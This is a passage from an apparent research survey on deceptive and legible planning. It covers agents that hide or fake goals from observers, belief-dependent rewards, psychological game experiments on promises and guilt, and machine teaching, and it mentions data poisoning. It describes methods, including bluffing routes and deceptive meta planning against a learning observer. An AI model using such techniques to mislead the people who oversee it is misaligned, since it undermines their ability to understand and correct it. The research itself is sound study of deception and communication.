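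Simple rules did worse in a second study, with 240 people and four goals. Going first to the decoy nearest the real goal misled few people because that decoy lay on the shortest path. Dragan and colleagues' method led to about as many wrong first guesses as the new planner, but when people also named a second choice, the new planner was significantly better at keeping the real goal out of both answers.

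These studies support searching over whole routes more than the treatment of randomness, since every move on the first study's grid succeeded. Savas and colleagues demonstrated how randomness is handled on a map of Manhattan with real traffic speeds. When the driver had to arrive within 30 minutes with 80% probability, the planner chose a shortest path. When the limit was 40 minutes, the driver had time to go towards the decoy first, and the planner chose a route that did so.

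*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* uses similar penalties but plans only a few steps at a time, so an agent can adjust when a goal moves or an obstacle appears. It can also plan for several agents together, but if their penalties are linked, the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents. With four possible moves per step and three steps of lookahead, three agents have 192 plans to compare if their penalties are independent and 262,144 joint plans if they are linked.

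### Hiding a goal without a map

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* replaces the map with learned value functions. The agent first learns how much future reward to expect from each action, separately for its real goal and for each decoy. Taking an action with a much lower expected reward for some goal than the best available action is evidence that the agent isn't pursuing that goal.

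The agent can use these values in two ways. An ambiguous agent considers only actions that bring it closer to its real goal, and picks the one that leaves an observer most uncertain about that goal. It ignores any decoy it is no longer approaching, because trying to keep every goal plausible would make it zigzag. An "irrational" agent weighs progress towards its real goal against how little sense its path makes for any goal.

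The researchers tested both on 40 path-planning problems and ten Pac-Man maps. They scored each path by subtracting the real goal's probability from that of the most likely decoy, then averaging the difference along the path. An honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguous agent −0.16, and the irrational agent between −0.13 and −0.01, depending on how much weight it gave to irrationality. Every average is below zero, so the agents mostly hid their goals rather than making a decoy look more likely. The most irrational agent sometimes traveled more than four times as far as necessary.

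They also showed partial paths to 69 people, who had been warned that the agent might be hiding its goal. The deceptive agents misled people more when there were five possible goals than when there were three. With three goals and 75% of the path visible, people identified the ambiguous agent's goal slightly more often than the honest agent's, by less than three percentage points. Early in the honest agent's path, people tended to think a decoy was more likely than the real goal, perhaps because the warning made them suspect a bluff.

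### An observer who can close a street

A small change in an observer's belief may not change what she does. Suppose the observer in the town can close one street to lengthen the man's trip. Closing one near the theater would add ten blocks to a trip there, and closing one near the station would add two blocks to a trip to the station. If she thinks the two goals are equally likely, she expects the first closure to add five blocks and the second to add one, so she closes the street near the theater. Keeping her belief at 50% doesn't help the man. He has to lower her belief that he is going to the theater to below one in six. The western route lowers it to 12% if she assumes softmax choice with β = 1.

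Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, build this reasoning into the planner. For each place on the map, they work out what the observer would believe and which obstacle she would therefore choose. They then attach one of two penalties to that place:

- the real cost to the agent of the obstacle she would choose, which encourages exaggeration
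- the highest cost she would expect to impose, which encourages ambiguity

The rest is the linear program that Savas and colleagues use. Both penalties favor paths that reveal little that would help the observer choose an obstacle.

Suttle and colleagues used two grid maps to compare these planners with Savas and colleagues' methods and with a cautious planner that prepares for the worst possible obstacle. The older methods sometimes made detours to confuse the observer about goals whose routes she could not block. The new planners did best when the observer acted during a "critical deception window", when the agent's location strongly affects both her belief and how much an obstacle would hinder the agent. The window covered steps 1 to 5 on the first map and steps 19 to 30 on the second. Within it, the new planners matched or beat the cautious one and generally beat the older methods. The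 exception was the older ambiguous planner, which did better after step 26 on the second map. Outside the window, the older methods did better on the first map, and results on the second were mixed. It is hard to say from only two maps how often such a window matters.

### An observer who learns between trips

A truck that carries cash along the same streets every week gives a thief many chances to learn. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a traveler and an observer who both adapt. On each trip, the observer sees the first 40% to 60% of the path and assigns a probability to each of five destinations. She then learns the whole path and the true destination, and updates her model. The traveler learns what she predicted and updates his policy.

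In the experiments, the observer is a neural network that has already learned to recognize destinations from shortest paths. A method built for a fixed observer, such as the ambiguous agent described above, does well at first because its paths differ from those the network trained on. But its routes hardly change between trips, so the network soon learns which destination each opening stretch leads to. By the last trip, it identifies the destination early in the path.

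The obvious remedy is to reward the traveler for lowering the observer's latest prediction and to update his policy after every trip. This helps, but he always adjusts to what the observer knew during the last trip, and by the next one the observer has learned from that trip too. Cao and colleagues call this "adaptation lag" and find that it builds up over repeated trips.

Their method, deceptive meta planning, updates the traveler's policy at two levels. After each trip, it makes an ordinary update using this reward:

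reward for traveling + (1 − P(true goal | part of the path seen)) × reward for arriving

It also penalizes the traveler based on the KL divergence between the observer's prediction and a uniform distribution over the five destinations. This discourages the traveler from making the observer confident of any destination, including a decoy, so the method aims to conceal the destination.

The second level changes the policy from which those updates start. After every M trips, the method measures how well the traveler does once he has adapted, and adjusts his starting policy to improve that result:

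new starting policy = old starting policy − step size × gradient of the loss after M updates

The aim is to find a starting policy that a few updates can turn into a good response to whatever the observer has just learned. Cao and colleagues show that the full gradient includes a term for how the traveler's path will change the observer's model, so following it would take the observer's learning into account in advance. However, to save computation, their program leaves out the second-order derivatives this argument relies on. The experiments therefore show that two-level updating helps, but not that it helps by anticipating the observer. The much more varied routes it produces could also explain the improvement.

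Cao and colleagues ran 400 trips per run, using 100 random seeds on maps of 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 squares, with M set to 2. Throughout the 400 trips, the observer gave the true goal a lower probability under deceptive meta planning than under an honest planner, two older ambiguity methods, or updates after each trip alone, though the paths were slightly longer. With M = 1, the advantage over updating after each trip largely disappeared. Intermediate values of M worked best, and very large values made the second level react too slowly.

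In a harder test, pirates chased the traveler by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. The researchers ran 100 trials with the travelers and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 trips. The pirates caught the traveler more often as the observer gained experience, whichever method the traveler used, but the increase was slowest under deceptive meta planning.

The results are harder to interpret because the appendix describes the true destination in two conflicting ways, as changing at random from trip to trip and as chosen once at the start of an experiment. If it stayed the same for 400 trips, the observer could learn it without watching the path.

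### The observer who expects an efficient, honest traveler

Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their observer is naive, meaning she doesn't expect deception, and that she assumes travelers are rational. Most later planners rely on both assumptions, including Suttle and colleagues' method for an observer who intervenes. Cao and colleagues' observer starts with the same assumptions but can learn to drop them.

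The man can mislead her only if she expects him to travel efficiently. Savas and colleagues show that as the efficiency she expects falls, all goals start to look equally likely whatever the agent does, and their planner returns to the shortest path. The planner also needs an accurate model of what she expects. Savas and colleagues assume it has one, and leave open how much worse the deception works if the model is wrong.

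If she expects deception, a bluff that he always uses reveals his destination, as it would in the hall or with the robot arm. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, don't assume a naive observer and look for an equilibrium. For every block the traveler walks, a defender sends one unit of defense to one of two goals, and the traveler wants as little defense as possible at his own goal. The defender's best rule is to defend the goal she initially thought more likely whenever he comes closer to it than he has been before, and to defend the other goal otherwise.

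If the defender initially thinks the theater is the more likely destination, a man going there will meet at least ten units of defense whatever route he takes, because he has to cover the ten blocks between his start and the theater. Deception can't reduce the defense below what he would face if she knew his goal. A man going to the station can still gain from deception. If he walks north beside the building before turning west, five of his 12 blocks bring him closer to the theater than before, so he meets seven units at the station instead of 12. In equilibrium, travelers going to the theater sometimes take longer routes too, so that the defender can't do better by changing her rule.

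## Rewards that depend on what others believe

The objectives of the robot arms and travelers above often included the observer's belief, but most of those observers judged an agent only by where it was. Planning is much harder when the observer also remembers how the agent got there. Economists have also studied rewards that depend on beliefs, in people who would feel guilty about disappointing someone who trusted them.

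### Four rewards for the man in the hall

Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, define an observer-aware Markov decision process as a list of eight things:

⟨S, A, T, γ, ι, Θ, B, R⟩

The first five elements make up an ordinary decision process without its reward: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a starting state. Θ is the set of types the observer considers, such as the agent's possible goals. B maps any history of states and actions to the belief the agent assumes the observer would then hold. R(s, a, b) is the reward for taking action a in state s while the observer holds belief b.

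The man in the hall again wants door A, on the left, and the woman watching him assumes he makes softmax choices with β = 1. Each step now reduces his reward by 1 plus three times a penalty that depends on what she believes after the step. The table gives his total undiscounted reward on three routes for four choices of penalty. The "certainty" penalty is one minus the entropy of her belief in bits, so it is zero when she gives each door a 50% probability and one when she is sure.

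| Route to door A | No penalty | Penalty: her belief in B | Penalty: her certainty | Penalty: her belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left twice, then ahead | −6 | −6.5 | −21.4 | −23.5 |
| Ahead to the wall, then left | −6 | −12.4 | −10.0 | −17.6 |
| Right once, ahead to the wall, then left | −8 | −23.1 | −19.1 | −16.9 |

With no penalty, he takes a shortest route, which makes him predictable in the simplest sense. Changing only R changes which route is best. Penalizing her belief in the wrong door makes the legible route best, penalizing her certainty makes concealment best, and penalizing her belief in the right door makes the bluff best. If the penalty's weight were 2 instead of 3, the bluff would no longer be worth its two extra steps.

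Miura and Zilberstein use slightly different formulas. For legibility, their reward is minus the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true type. An agent that conceals its type earns a reward for the entropy of the observer's belief, but it also needs a reward for its task, because otherwise it could stay obscure by doing nothing. They can also add a type that acts at random and penalize the observer's belief in it, which makes the agent's behavior look purposeful. In their maze, a legible agent detours away from the wrong goal, and the detour shrinks when this penalty is added to the legibility reward.

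An agent's type can be something other than its goal, such as what it has noticed or what it can do. In one of the paper's examples, the observer doesn't know whether a car has noticed a pedestrian, and the most legible policy is to brake immediately and keep braking until the car stops. In another, a robot picks up an awkwardly shaped block and puts it down again, only to show that it can lift it.

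### Why the agent has to keep track of the past

When the man's reward depends on what the observer believes, his best next step depends on her belief as well as his location, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process it depends only on his location. Suppose she initially considers three types equally likely: a man who wants door A, a man who wants door B, and a man who wanders at random. He steps left and then right, returning to where he started. Her belief that he is wandering has risen from 33% to 65%, so the same spot now has a different value to him.

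If the observer updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the planning agent doesn't need to remember every step. He can plan by treating his position and her current belief as a single ordinary state. But almost every history can produce a new belief, so there are far more of these combined states than positions.

Miura and Zilberstein proved that planning over a fixed number of steps against a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof uses the observer's belief to encode which variables in a logical formula are true. Each type stands for a variable, the agent's moves rule types in or out, and the reward depends on whether the resulting assignment makes the formula true. Even in a world without chance, finding the best policy that depends only on the current state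 is NP-hard.

This is still easier than the interactive POMDP, whose difficulty researchers believe to be doubly exponential. It is easier because it makes strong assumptions: the observer only watches, the agent knows how she interprets what she sees, and both see the state of the world. An agent that faces a suspicious observer can use the same framework only if its designer includes her suspicion in B.

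In tests with a one-hour limit, an exact search failed on some of the maze and car problems. A method that samples possible futures improved on the ordinary policy in every problem except one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, round the observer's belief to the nearest point on a grid, which gives comparable results with guarantees on the error.

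### An observer who sees only part of the maze

In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) drop the assumption that the observer sees everything. They add a set of observations and the probability of each, but the agent still knows what the observer has seen. The quantity the observer is guessing can now change over time, so it can be the agent's next action as well as its goal. The problem remains PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

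In one maze, the observer can see only one row of cells, and the agent tries to reveal that it is heading for the left of three goals. It goes to the leftmost visible cell and steps in and out of it several times before going on. This makes the trip longer, but the observer is more confident about the goal for the rest of the way. When the remaining path is short, the agent skips these extra steps. An agent that only tries to look purposeful crosses the row at a middle cell, which is consistent with all three goals.

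Another of their agents had a reward that depended only on whether the observer could predict its next action, and it never reached its goal. It entered a dead end and kept trying to move down. The observer thought it was probably in a different corridor, where moving down made sense, so she predicted every action correctly while being wrong about where the agent was. Adding a small penalty for each move fixed the problem.

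### Robbers who keep coming back

Three years before Miura and Zilberstein, Ornik and Topcu (2018) defined a "belief-induced reward" in *Deception in Optimal Control*. It depends on the agent's state, its action, the time and the adversary's belief. In their main example, robbers earn 10 for every step they spend at their target bank while the police suspect another one, and lose 10 for every step there once the police suspect the right one. At each step, the police have a 10% chance of switching their suspicion to a bank the robbers have just approached or are standing in.

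Robbers who go straight to the bank and stay there lose close to 10 per step. The best policy earns about 3.9 per step on average over 2,000 steps. The robbers stay at the bank until the police catch on, leave, approach another bank until the police believe that one is the target, and then return to the first. Robbers who know only that the chance of a switch is between 5% and 20%, and plan for the worst case, still earn about 3.5. They do considerably worse if they can't tell what the police currently believe, but still far better than if they went straight to the bank and stayed.

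Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that these police are easy to fool because they remember only their latest suspicion, so the same trick keeps working. Their definition of deception is also broad, since it covers any use of knowledge about how an adversary's beliefs change and affect the reward. A robot that used such knowledge to make its goal clear would meet the mathematical part of the definition.

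In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, the belief-induced reward is a weighted sum of the task reward and a measure of deception. According to the paper, the resulting policy is optimal only if the planner's model of the observer is correct.

### Training without an observer

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, avoid modeling the observer at all. They train an agent alone to maximize

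E[reward] + λ · I(action; goal | state)

where I is the mutual information between the agent's action and its goal, given its state. To estimate it, they average the KL divergence between how the agent acts when it has a particular goal and how it acts on average over all goals. A positive λ makes the agent share its goal and a negative λ makes it hide it.

Their first test was a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in each top corner. With a positive λ, the agent moved sideways immediately from most squares. With a negative λ, it went up as far as it could before turning, which hid the goal without making the path longer. The researchers then froze the agent's policy and trained a second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first. The second agent took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first agent hid it.

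In a second game, the first agent could pick up a key that opened only the correct door, or hide its goal by going further for a master key that opened both. With a negative λ, it learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. A second agent reached the correct door first or tied much less than half the time when trained against these agents, but nearly always when trained against agents that revealed their goal or had no information term.

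If the mutual information is zero, nobody can guess the goal from the actions better than chance. High mutual information doesn't guarantee that an observer can infer the goal, because one who doesn't know the agent's habits can misread its actions, as with the man in the hall who always steps away from his door. The second agent could learn the first agent's habits during training, but a person seeing a robot for the first time wouldn't know its habits.

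### A trustee who would feel guilty

In all these cases, a designer put a belief into the reward, but people may have such rewards by nature. In standard game theory, the payoff at the end of a game doesn't depend on what anyone expected. In 1989, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which payoffs can also depend on the players' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory in several ways, including to beliefs that change during play.

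*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studies a game that two people play once. The first player can stay out, in which case each gets $5. If she goes in, the second player, the trustee, chooses whether to roll a die. If he doesn't roll, he gets $14 and she gets nothing. If he rolls, he gets $10, and she gets $12 unless the die comes up 1, in which case she gets nothing, so her average is $10. She never learns what he chose, so if she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he didn't roll or the die came up 1.

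A trustee who cares only about money doesn't roll, so a first player who expects this stays out. A guilt-averse trustee minds giving her less than he thinks she expects. If τ is his estimate of the probability she gave to his rolling, he thinks she expected 10τ dollars, and his payoff from not rolling is

14 − γ · 10τ

where γ is his sensitivity to guilt. He rolls if this is less than 10, which means if γτ is more than 0.4.

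Suppose γ is 0.7. If he thinks she put the chance of his rolling at 46%, not rolling is worth 10.78 to him, so he keeps the money. If he thinks she put it at 64%, not rolling is worth only 9.52, so he rolls. A promise can therefore change what he wants to do if it raises her expectations and he knows it has. If γ is 0.9 and she cares only about her average earnings, he doesn't need to promise. She goes in only if she thinks he is at least 50% likely to roll, and he can infer this from her choice, which lowers the value of not rolling to 9.5 or less. This is one reason to let beliefs change during play.

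But guilt doesn't always make the trustee honest. At γ = 0.7, he would do best if she thought he was just over 50% likely to roll. She would then go in, and he could keep the $14 and lose about 3.5 to guilt, for a total of almost 10.5. He would prefer this false belief to the true belief that he will roll, which leaves him with 10.

### Do people keep promises out of guilt?

Charness and Dufwenberg paid participants for their choices, and afterwards for accurate guesses about each other. When the trustee could first send a written message, 67% of trustees rolled, compared with 44% when nobody could send one. The share of pairs in which the first player went in and the trustee rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Messages from the first player had no significant effect. In the two versions of the game with messages from trustees, 79% of trustees who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those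 who made no such promise.

Trustees' average estimate of what the first player expected was 46% without messages and 64% with them, and trustees who rolled gave higher estimates than those who didn't. This fits guilt aversion, but it doesn't show that the expectations caused the rolling, because trustees who had already decided to roll may have assumed that others expected it. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* rules out a different explanation, that people were trying to impress the experimenter, because its double-blind version of the experiment gave statistically indistinguishable results.

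*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated promises from expectations by switching partners. In each round, pairs of students exchanged messages, and one student in each pair was chosen at random to decide whether to roll. Half of the deciders then got a new partner before deciding. Deciders knew about the switch and could read what their new partner had been told. The partners didn't know whether they had been switched, so those who had received a promise expected just as much whether or not they had been.

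| Deciders who had promised to roll | Their estimate of the partner's expectation (0 to 1) | Share who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner | 0.80 | 73% |
| New partner, promised a roll by someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| New partner, promised nothing | 0.62 | 52% |

Deciders were much more likely to honor their own promise than someone else's, although their estimates of the partner's expectations barely differed between the two cases. Among deciders with new partners, higher expectations made almost no difference to behavior. Vanberg concludes that people keep promises for their own sake. His results are strong evidence against a general guilt over disappointing others' expectations, but they would also fit a narrower guilt over disappointing expectations that one has raised oneself.

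In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let people send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and behavior was much the same as without messages. If a promise were binding in itself, its wording should hardly matter. They take their results as support mainly for guilt aversion. The two experiments support different explanations, and people may well be motivated both by guilt aversion and by the promise itself.

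### Caring about a belief or about its consequences

If the observer in the hall can't move from her chair, a man who only wants to avoid meeting her has no reason to bluff, so he takes a shortest route. But a man will still bluff if his reward penalizes her belief in door A.

The guilty trustee is like the second man. The first player makes her only choice before his decision takes effect and never learns what he did, so her expectations can't affect his earnings, but he still cares about them. The robbers' reward has a similar form, but they are more like the first man. They lose 10 when the police suspect the right bank because the police would set a trap there. Ornik and Topcu include the trap's effect in the reward instead of modeling what the police do.

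Most belief terms in robotics stand in for a benefit that the belief usually brings. A designer rewards a robot arm for making its target clear because a person who knows the target can reach for the other bottle. The stand-in fails when the belief doesn't bring that benefit, as with the agent in the dead end, whose observer predicted every move and learned nothing useful. Miura and Zilberstein note that a full model of both agents would let a robot stop being legible when legibility doesn't help anyone, but such a model is much harder to solve.

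If a reward function includes a term that depends on what others believe, anyone who reads the function can see it. But an agent can have reason to deceive even without such a term, as when a buyer misleads a seller to get a lower price.

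## A teacher choosing what to demonstrate

A teacher also chooses his actions to shape what someone believes, but he and his student both want her beliefs to be true. He has no reason to deceive her, so his problem is to find the examples that will teach her the most. She can still end up with a false belief if she misjudges how he chose them.

### Two examples instead of a thousand

A heater's dial runs from 0 to 1, and the heater comes on at 0.3 or higher. A student wants to find this threshold to within about 0.001. If she sees the heater tried at random settings, she learns only that the threshold lies between the highest setting that left it off and the lowest that turned it on. With n random settings, that gap is roughly 1/n wide, so she needs on the order of 1,000. If she can choose the settings, she can keep trying the middle of the remaining range. Each try halves the range, so ten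 are enough. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to show her only two examples, the heater off at 0.2995 and on at 0.3005.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a threshold like this one to introduce machine teaching, the study of how to choose data for a learner. To find the threshold with precision ε, a learner needs about 1/ε random examples or about log₂(1/ε) well-chosen questions, a difference that *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes as an exponential speedup. A teacher needs two examples, however small ε is. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) places them ε/2 on either side of the threshold.

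In general, the teacher looks for the set of examples D that minimizes

distance of the learner's conclusion from the target + η · cost of D

where the conclusion is whatever the learner's method produces from D, and η sets how much the cost matters. The target doesn't have to be true. Zhu and colleagues treat data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that a system learns something harmful, as the same problem with a different target.

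A well-meaning teacher may do best with a false example. Suppose a program estimates the slope of a line through the origin by ridge regression, a method that pulls estimates towards zero. The true slope is 2. With the strength of the pull set to 1, the program estimates a slope of 1 from the true point (1, 2) and the correct slope of 2 from the false point (1, 4). True examples can also lead to a false conclusion. If the student with the heater always guesses the midpoint, and her teacher shows her that it is off at 0.29 and on at 1, she will put the threshold at 0.645. Zhu and colleagues distinguish honest teachers, who can use only correct labels, from lying teachers, who can use any. This distinction is about the examples and doesn't determine whether the learner ends up with a true belief.

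### A learner who allows for the teacher

Most learners in machine teaching treat the teacher's examples like any other data. A student who knows that someone chose the examples to help her can infer more from them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the two sides with a pair of equations:

P_teacher(example | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | example)^α

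P_learner(concept | example) ∝ P_teacher(example | concept) · P(concept)

The teacher favors examples that would make the learner believe in the right concept. The parameter α, set to 1, controls how strong this preference is. The learner applies Bayes' rule, taking the teacher's preferences into account. Since the teacher's and learner's equations depend on each other, the computation starts with a learner who thinks the examples are random and repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

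Suppose a gardener has three plots in a row. He has planted bulbs in one, two or all three, without leaving a gap. He digs in two plots to show a visitor where the bulbs are. She sees a bulb in the first plot and none in the third. If she thinks he picked the plots at random, the second plot is equally likely to have bulbs or not.

If the gardener is trying to help, the second plot, which he didn't dig, is more likely to have bulbs. If only the first plot had bulbs, he could settle the matter by showing her that the second is empty, so he would dig in the first and third only 20% of the time. If the first two plots had bulbs, digging any two plots would not settle the matter, and he would dig in the first and third 33% of the time. Her probability that the second plot has bulbs therefore rises from 50% to 63%. If he then allows for her reasoning and she allows for his, it rises to 69%, and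 further rounds bring it close to 100%.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a larger game of this kind, in which the concept was a rectangle on a board. The 18 students who began as teachers marked points, and the computer labeled each one as inside or outside the rectangle. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were in the zone nearest the edge, much as the model predicts.

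Learners who saw two points inside the rectangle and believed a teacher had chosen them drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked their own points did not. But when one point was inside and the other outside, only learners who had already played the teacher tended to put the inside point in a corner. Shafto and colleagues suggest that working through the recursion is demanding, and that people who have taught can remember which examples they would use.

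### Showing instead of doing

A teacher who demonstrates a task has to both do it and explain it, and the best way to do it may explain little. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked people to move across a grid to one of three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half earned one if a partner who watched their moves without knowing the goal did well. For two of the goals, people showing a partner took the more revealing route in an average of 1.8 rounds out of three, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task. Those showing a partner chose legible motion, as the robot arm did, even though reaching the goal would reveal it anyway.

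A second experiment, with 58 people, used a harder lesson. The grid had orange, purple and blue tiles, and each color was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which makes eight possible sets of rules. White tiles were always safe, and the goal was worth 10 points. All the participants knew which colors were safe. Half of them were told in the instructions that another person would watch their route and apply what they had learned to a new grid, and that any points that person scored would add to the participant's own bonus.

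People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colors. The demonstrators also stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times in the other group. Despite these detours, they won about as many points.

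Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, explain these routes as planning over an observer's beliefs. The demonstrator imagines an observer who assumes that he is only doing the task, and values steps that move her towards the truth. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, write the reward for each step as

points + κ · (her belief in the true rules after the step − her belief before it)

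where κ is how much he cares about teaching. This is another belief-dependent reward. Adding the belief terms to an ordinary planner greatly improved its fit to the routes of people who were showing, but not significantly to the routes of people who were only doing the task. That argues against a simpler explanation, that people who are showing just move more randomly.

Other people then watched the routes and judged which colors were safe. Their odds of being right were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been showing rather than just doing the task. Telling them that the demonstrator meant to communicate raised the odds by only another 14%. Most of the benefit thus came from the teacher's choice of route, and little came from learners knowing that the route was meant to teach. A standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior,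 also learned more from showing than from doing, although it assumes that the demonstrator is not teaching.

People also took risks to teach an observer. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, with 80 participants, green tiles could throw a player over the next tile. "Strong" tiles did so three-quarters of the time and "weak" ones a quarter of the time. Players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile, so trying to jump one lost them 2.5 points on average from a strong tile and 7.5 from a weak one. An observer can infer from the attempt that the player thinks the tile is strong, even if the jump fails, but only by considering why he took the risk. A version of the model whose observer considers only how the tiles behave doesn't predict these extra risks.

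People who were showing jumped more often than people who were only playing, and more of their jumps were risky. They also more than doubled the odds that observers would judge the tiles correctly. This time, telling observers that the player meant to communicate made no difference. The belief terms improved the model's fit for both groups, though much more for those who were showing, so the model separates the groups less cleanly than it did with the colored tiles.

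### Why efficient work can be a poor lesson

A robot that learns by inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person it watches is pursuing her own goal efficiently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a person who wants the robot to help her should not always behave that way. They model the situation as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. This gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither is an explicit part of the objective.

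In the paper's example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She can make two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After watching her, it does best by acting on its average estimate of θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes that she makes whatever she values most.

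| What she makes | Value to her | Robot's estimate of θ | What the robot makes | Value to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is the efficient choice, but it makes the robot think she cares much more about staples than she does. Making one of each instead loses 0.02 on her own work but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The total is 92(1 − θ) if she makes two staples and 51 if she makes one of each. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An efficient worker would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

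A shared reward gives the teacher a reason to make the robot's belief useful, but not necessarily true. If she makes one of each item when θ = 0.45, a robot that assumes she is working efficiently becomes certain that she values the two items equally, which she knows is slightly wrong. A robot that understands her strategy concludes only that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55, which is true. As with the bluffs in the hall, whether the action misleads the observer depends on how the observer interprets it.

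Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot had to find its own way. When she demonstrated efficiently, she steered it straight to the most rewarding spot and kept it there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. When she chose a path to teach the robot, she took it to both rewarding areas, and it then collected more reward on average across 500 random reward functions. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed she was moderately efficient. If it assumed she was perfectly efficient, many different preferences would lead to the same path, so she could not show the robot which one was hers.

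The theory assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies beforehand, which reduces finding the best pair of strategies to solving a single POMDP. This is much easier than the general problem of planning for two agents with private information. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan.

### Expecting a lesson from someone who is just working

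In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it makes a worse mistake than one that wrongly assumes she isn't. The robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It starts out thinking this 50% likely, then sees a person take the pavement. Someone who is just walking would take the pavement half the time if the grass were allowed, and always if it were not, so a robot that assumes ordinary walking lowers its probability that the grass is allowed to 33%. Someone who is teaching would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that assumes teaching becomes certain that it is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking, whereas the first robot is only less sure than it could be if she was teaching.

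Milli and Dragan prove that the asymmetry holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. With the person's behavior named first and the robot's assumption second, the payoffs rank as follows:

(teaches, expects teaching) ≥ (teaches, expects work) ≥ (works, expects work) ≥ (works, expects teaching)

The proof has three steps. First, a robot that expects teaching responds in the best possible way to a teacher, so it does at least as well with her as a robot that expects work would. Second, a teacher does at least as well as an ordinary worker when the robot expects work, because she designs her teaching for that robot. Third, a robot that expects work responds in the best possible way to a worker, so it does at least as well with the worker as a robot that expects teaching would. Wrongly expecting a lesson is therefore never better than failing to recognize one, and can be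 worse.

They then tested both kinds of robot on the routes people had taken across the colored tiles. As expected from the proof, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the other robot did with people who were showing it. More surprisingly, it was also slightly less accurate than the other robot with people who were showing the task, though not significantly.

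One reason is that people don't all teach the way the model assumes. Of the people asked to show the task, only 70% were described better by the teaching model than by the ordinary one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, but it still beat the other robot, so this explains only part of the result. They also show that a model can be better at predicting people's actions but worse for inferring what they want, so fitting behavior more closely would not necessarily make the robot more accurate. They suggest making robots easier for people to teach instead.

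Despite these results, a robot that expects ordinary work still benefits when a person teaches it, as the standard algorithm did in the experiment by Ho and colleagues. A learner can go wrong when she believes that someone chose the evidence for her and draws extra conclusions from that belief. If the gardener dug in the first and third plots at random, a visitor who took him for a careful teacher would be nearly certain that the second plot held bulbs, when the chance was only 50%.

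### True examples that mislead

A learner makes the opposite mistake when she treats a teacher's selection as a random sample. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students 27 cards, each showing a line, and asked them to pick three that would teach someone how the lengths varied. Nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long line. This selection shows the middle and the extremes, which helps a learner who knows how it was made. But the lines ranged from 8 to 22 mm with a standard deviation of 3.4 mm. A learner who saw lines of 8, 15 and 22 mm and thought they were random would estimate a standard deviation of 7 mm, about twice the true figure.

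Another 84 people saw three cards each and rated how likely lines of other lengths were to belong to the same category. Some saw cards a teacher had picked and others saw random cards, but the researchers told half of each group that they were seeing the other kind. People who saw a teacher's cards but thought they were random accepted the widest range of lengths. People who saw random cards but thought a teacher had picked them accepted the narrowest. Every card was genuine, so the errors came only from what people believed about the selection. A teacher can prevent the first error by explaining how he chose the examples, but someone whose interests conflict with the learner's may prefer to leave it uncorrected.

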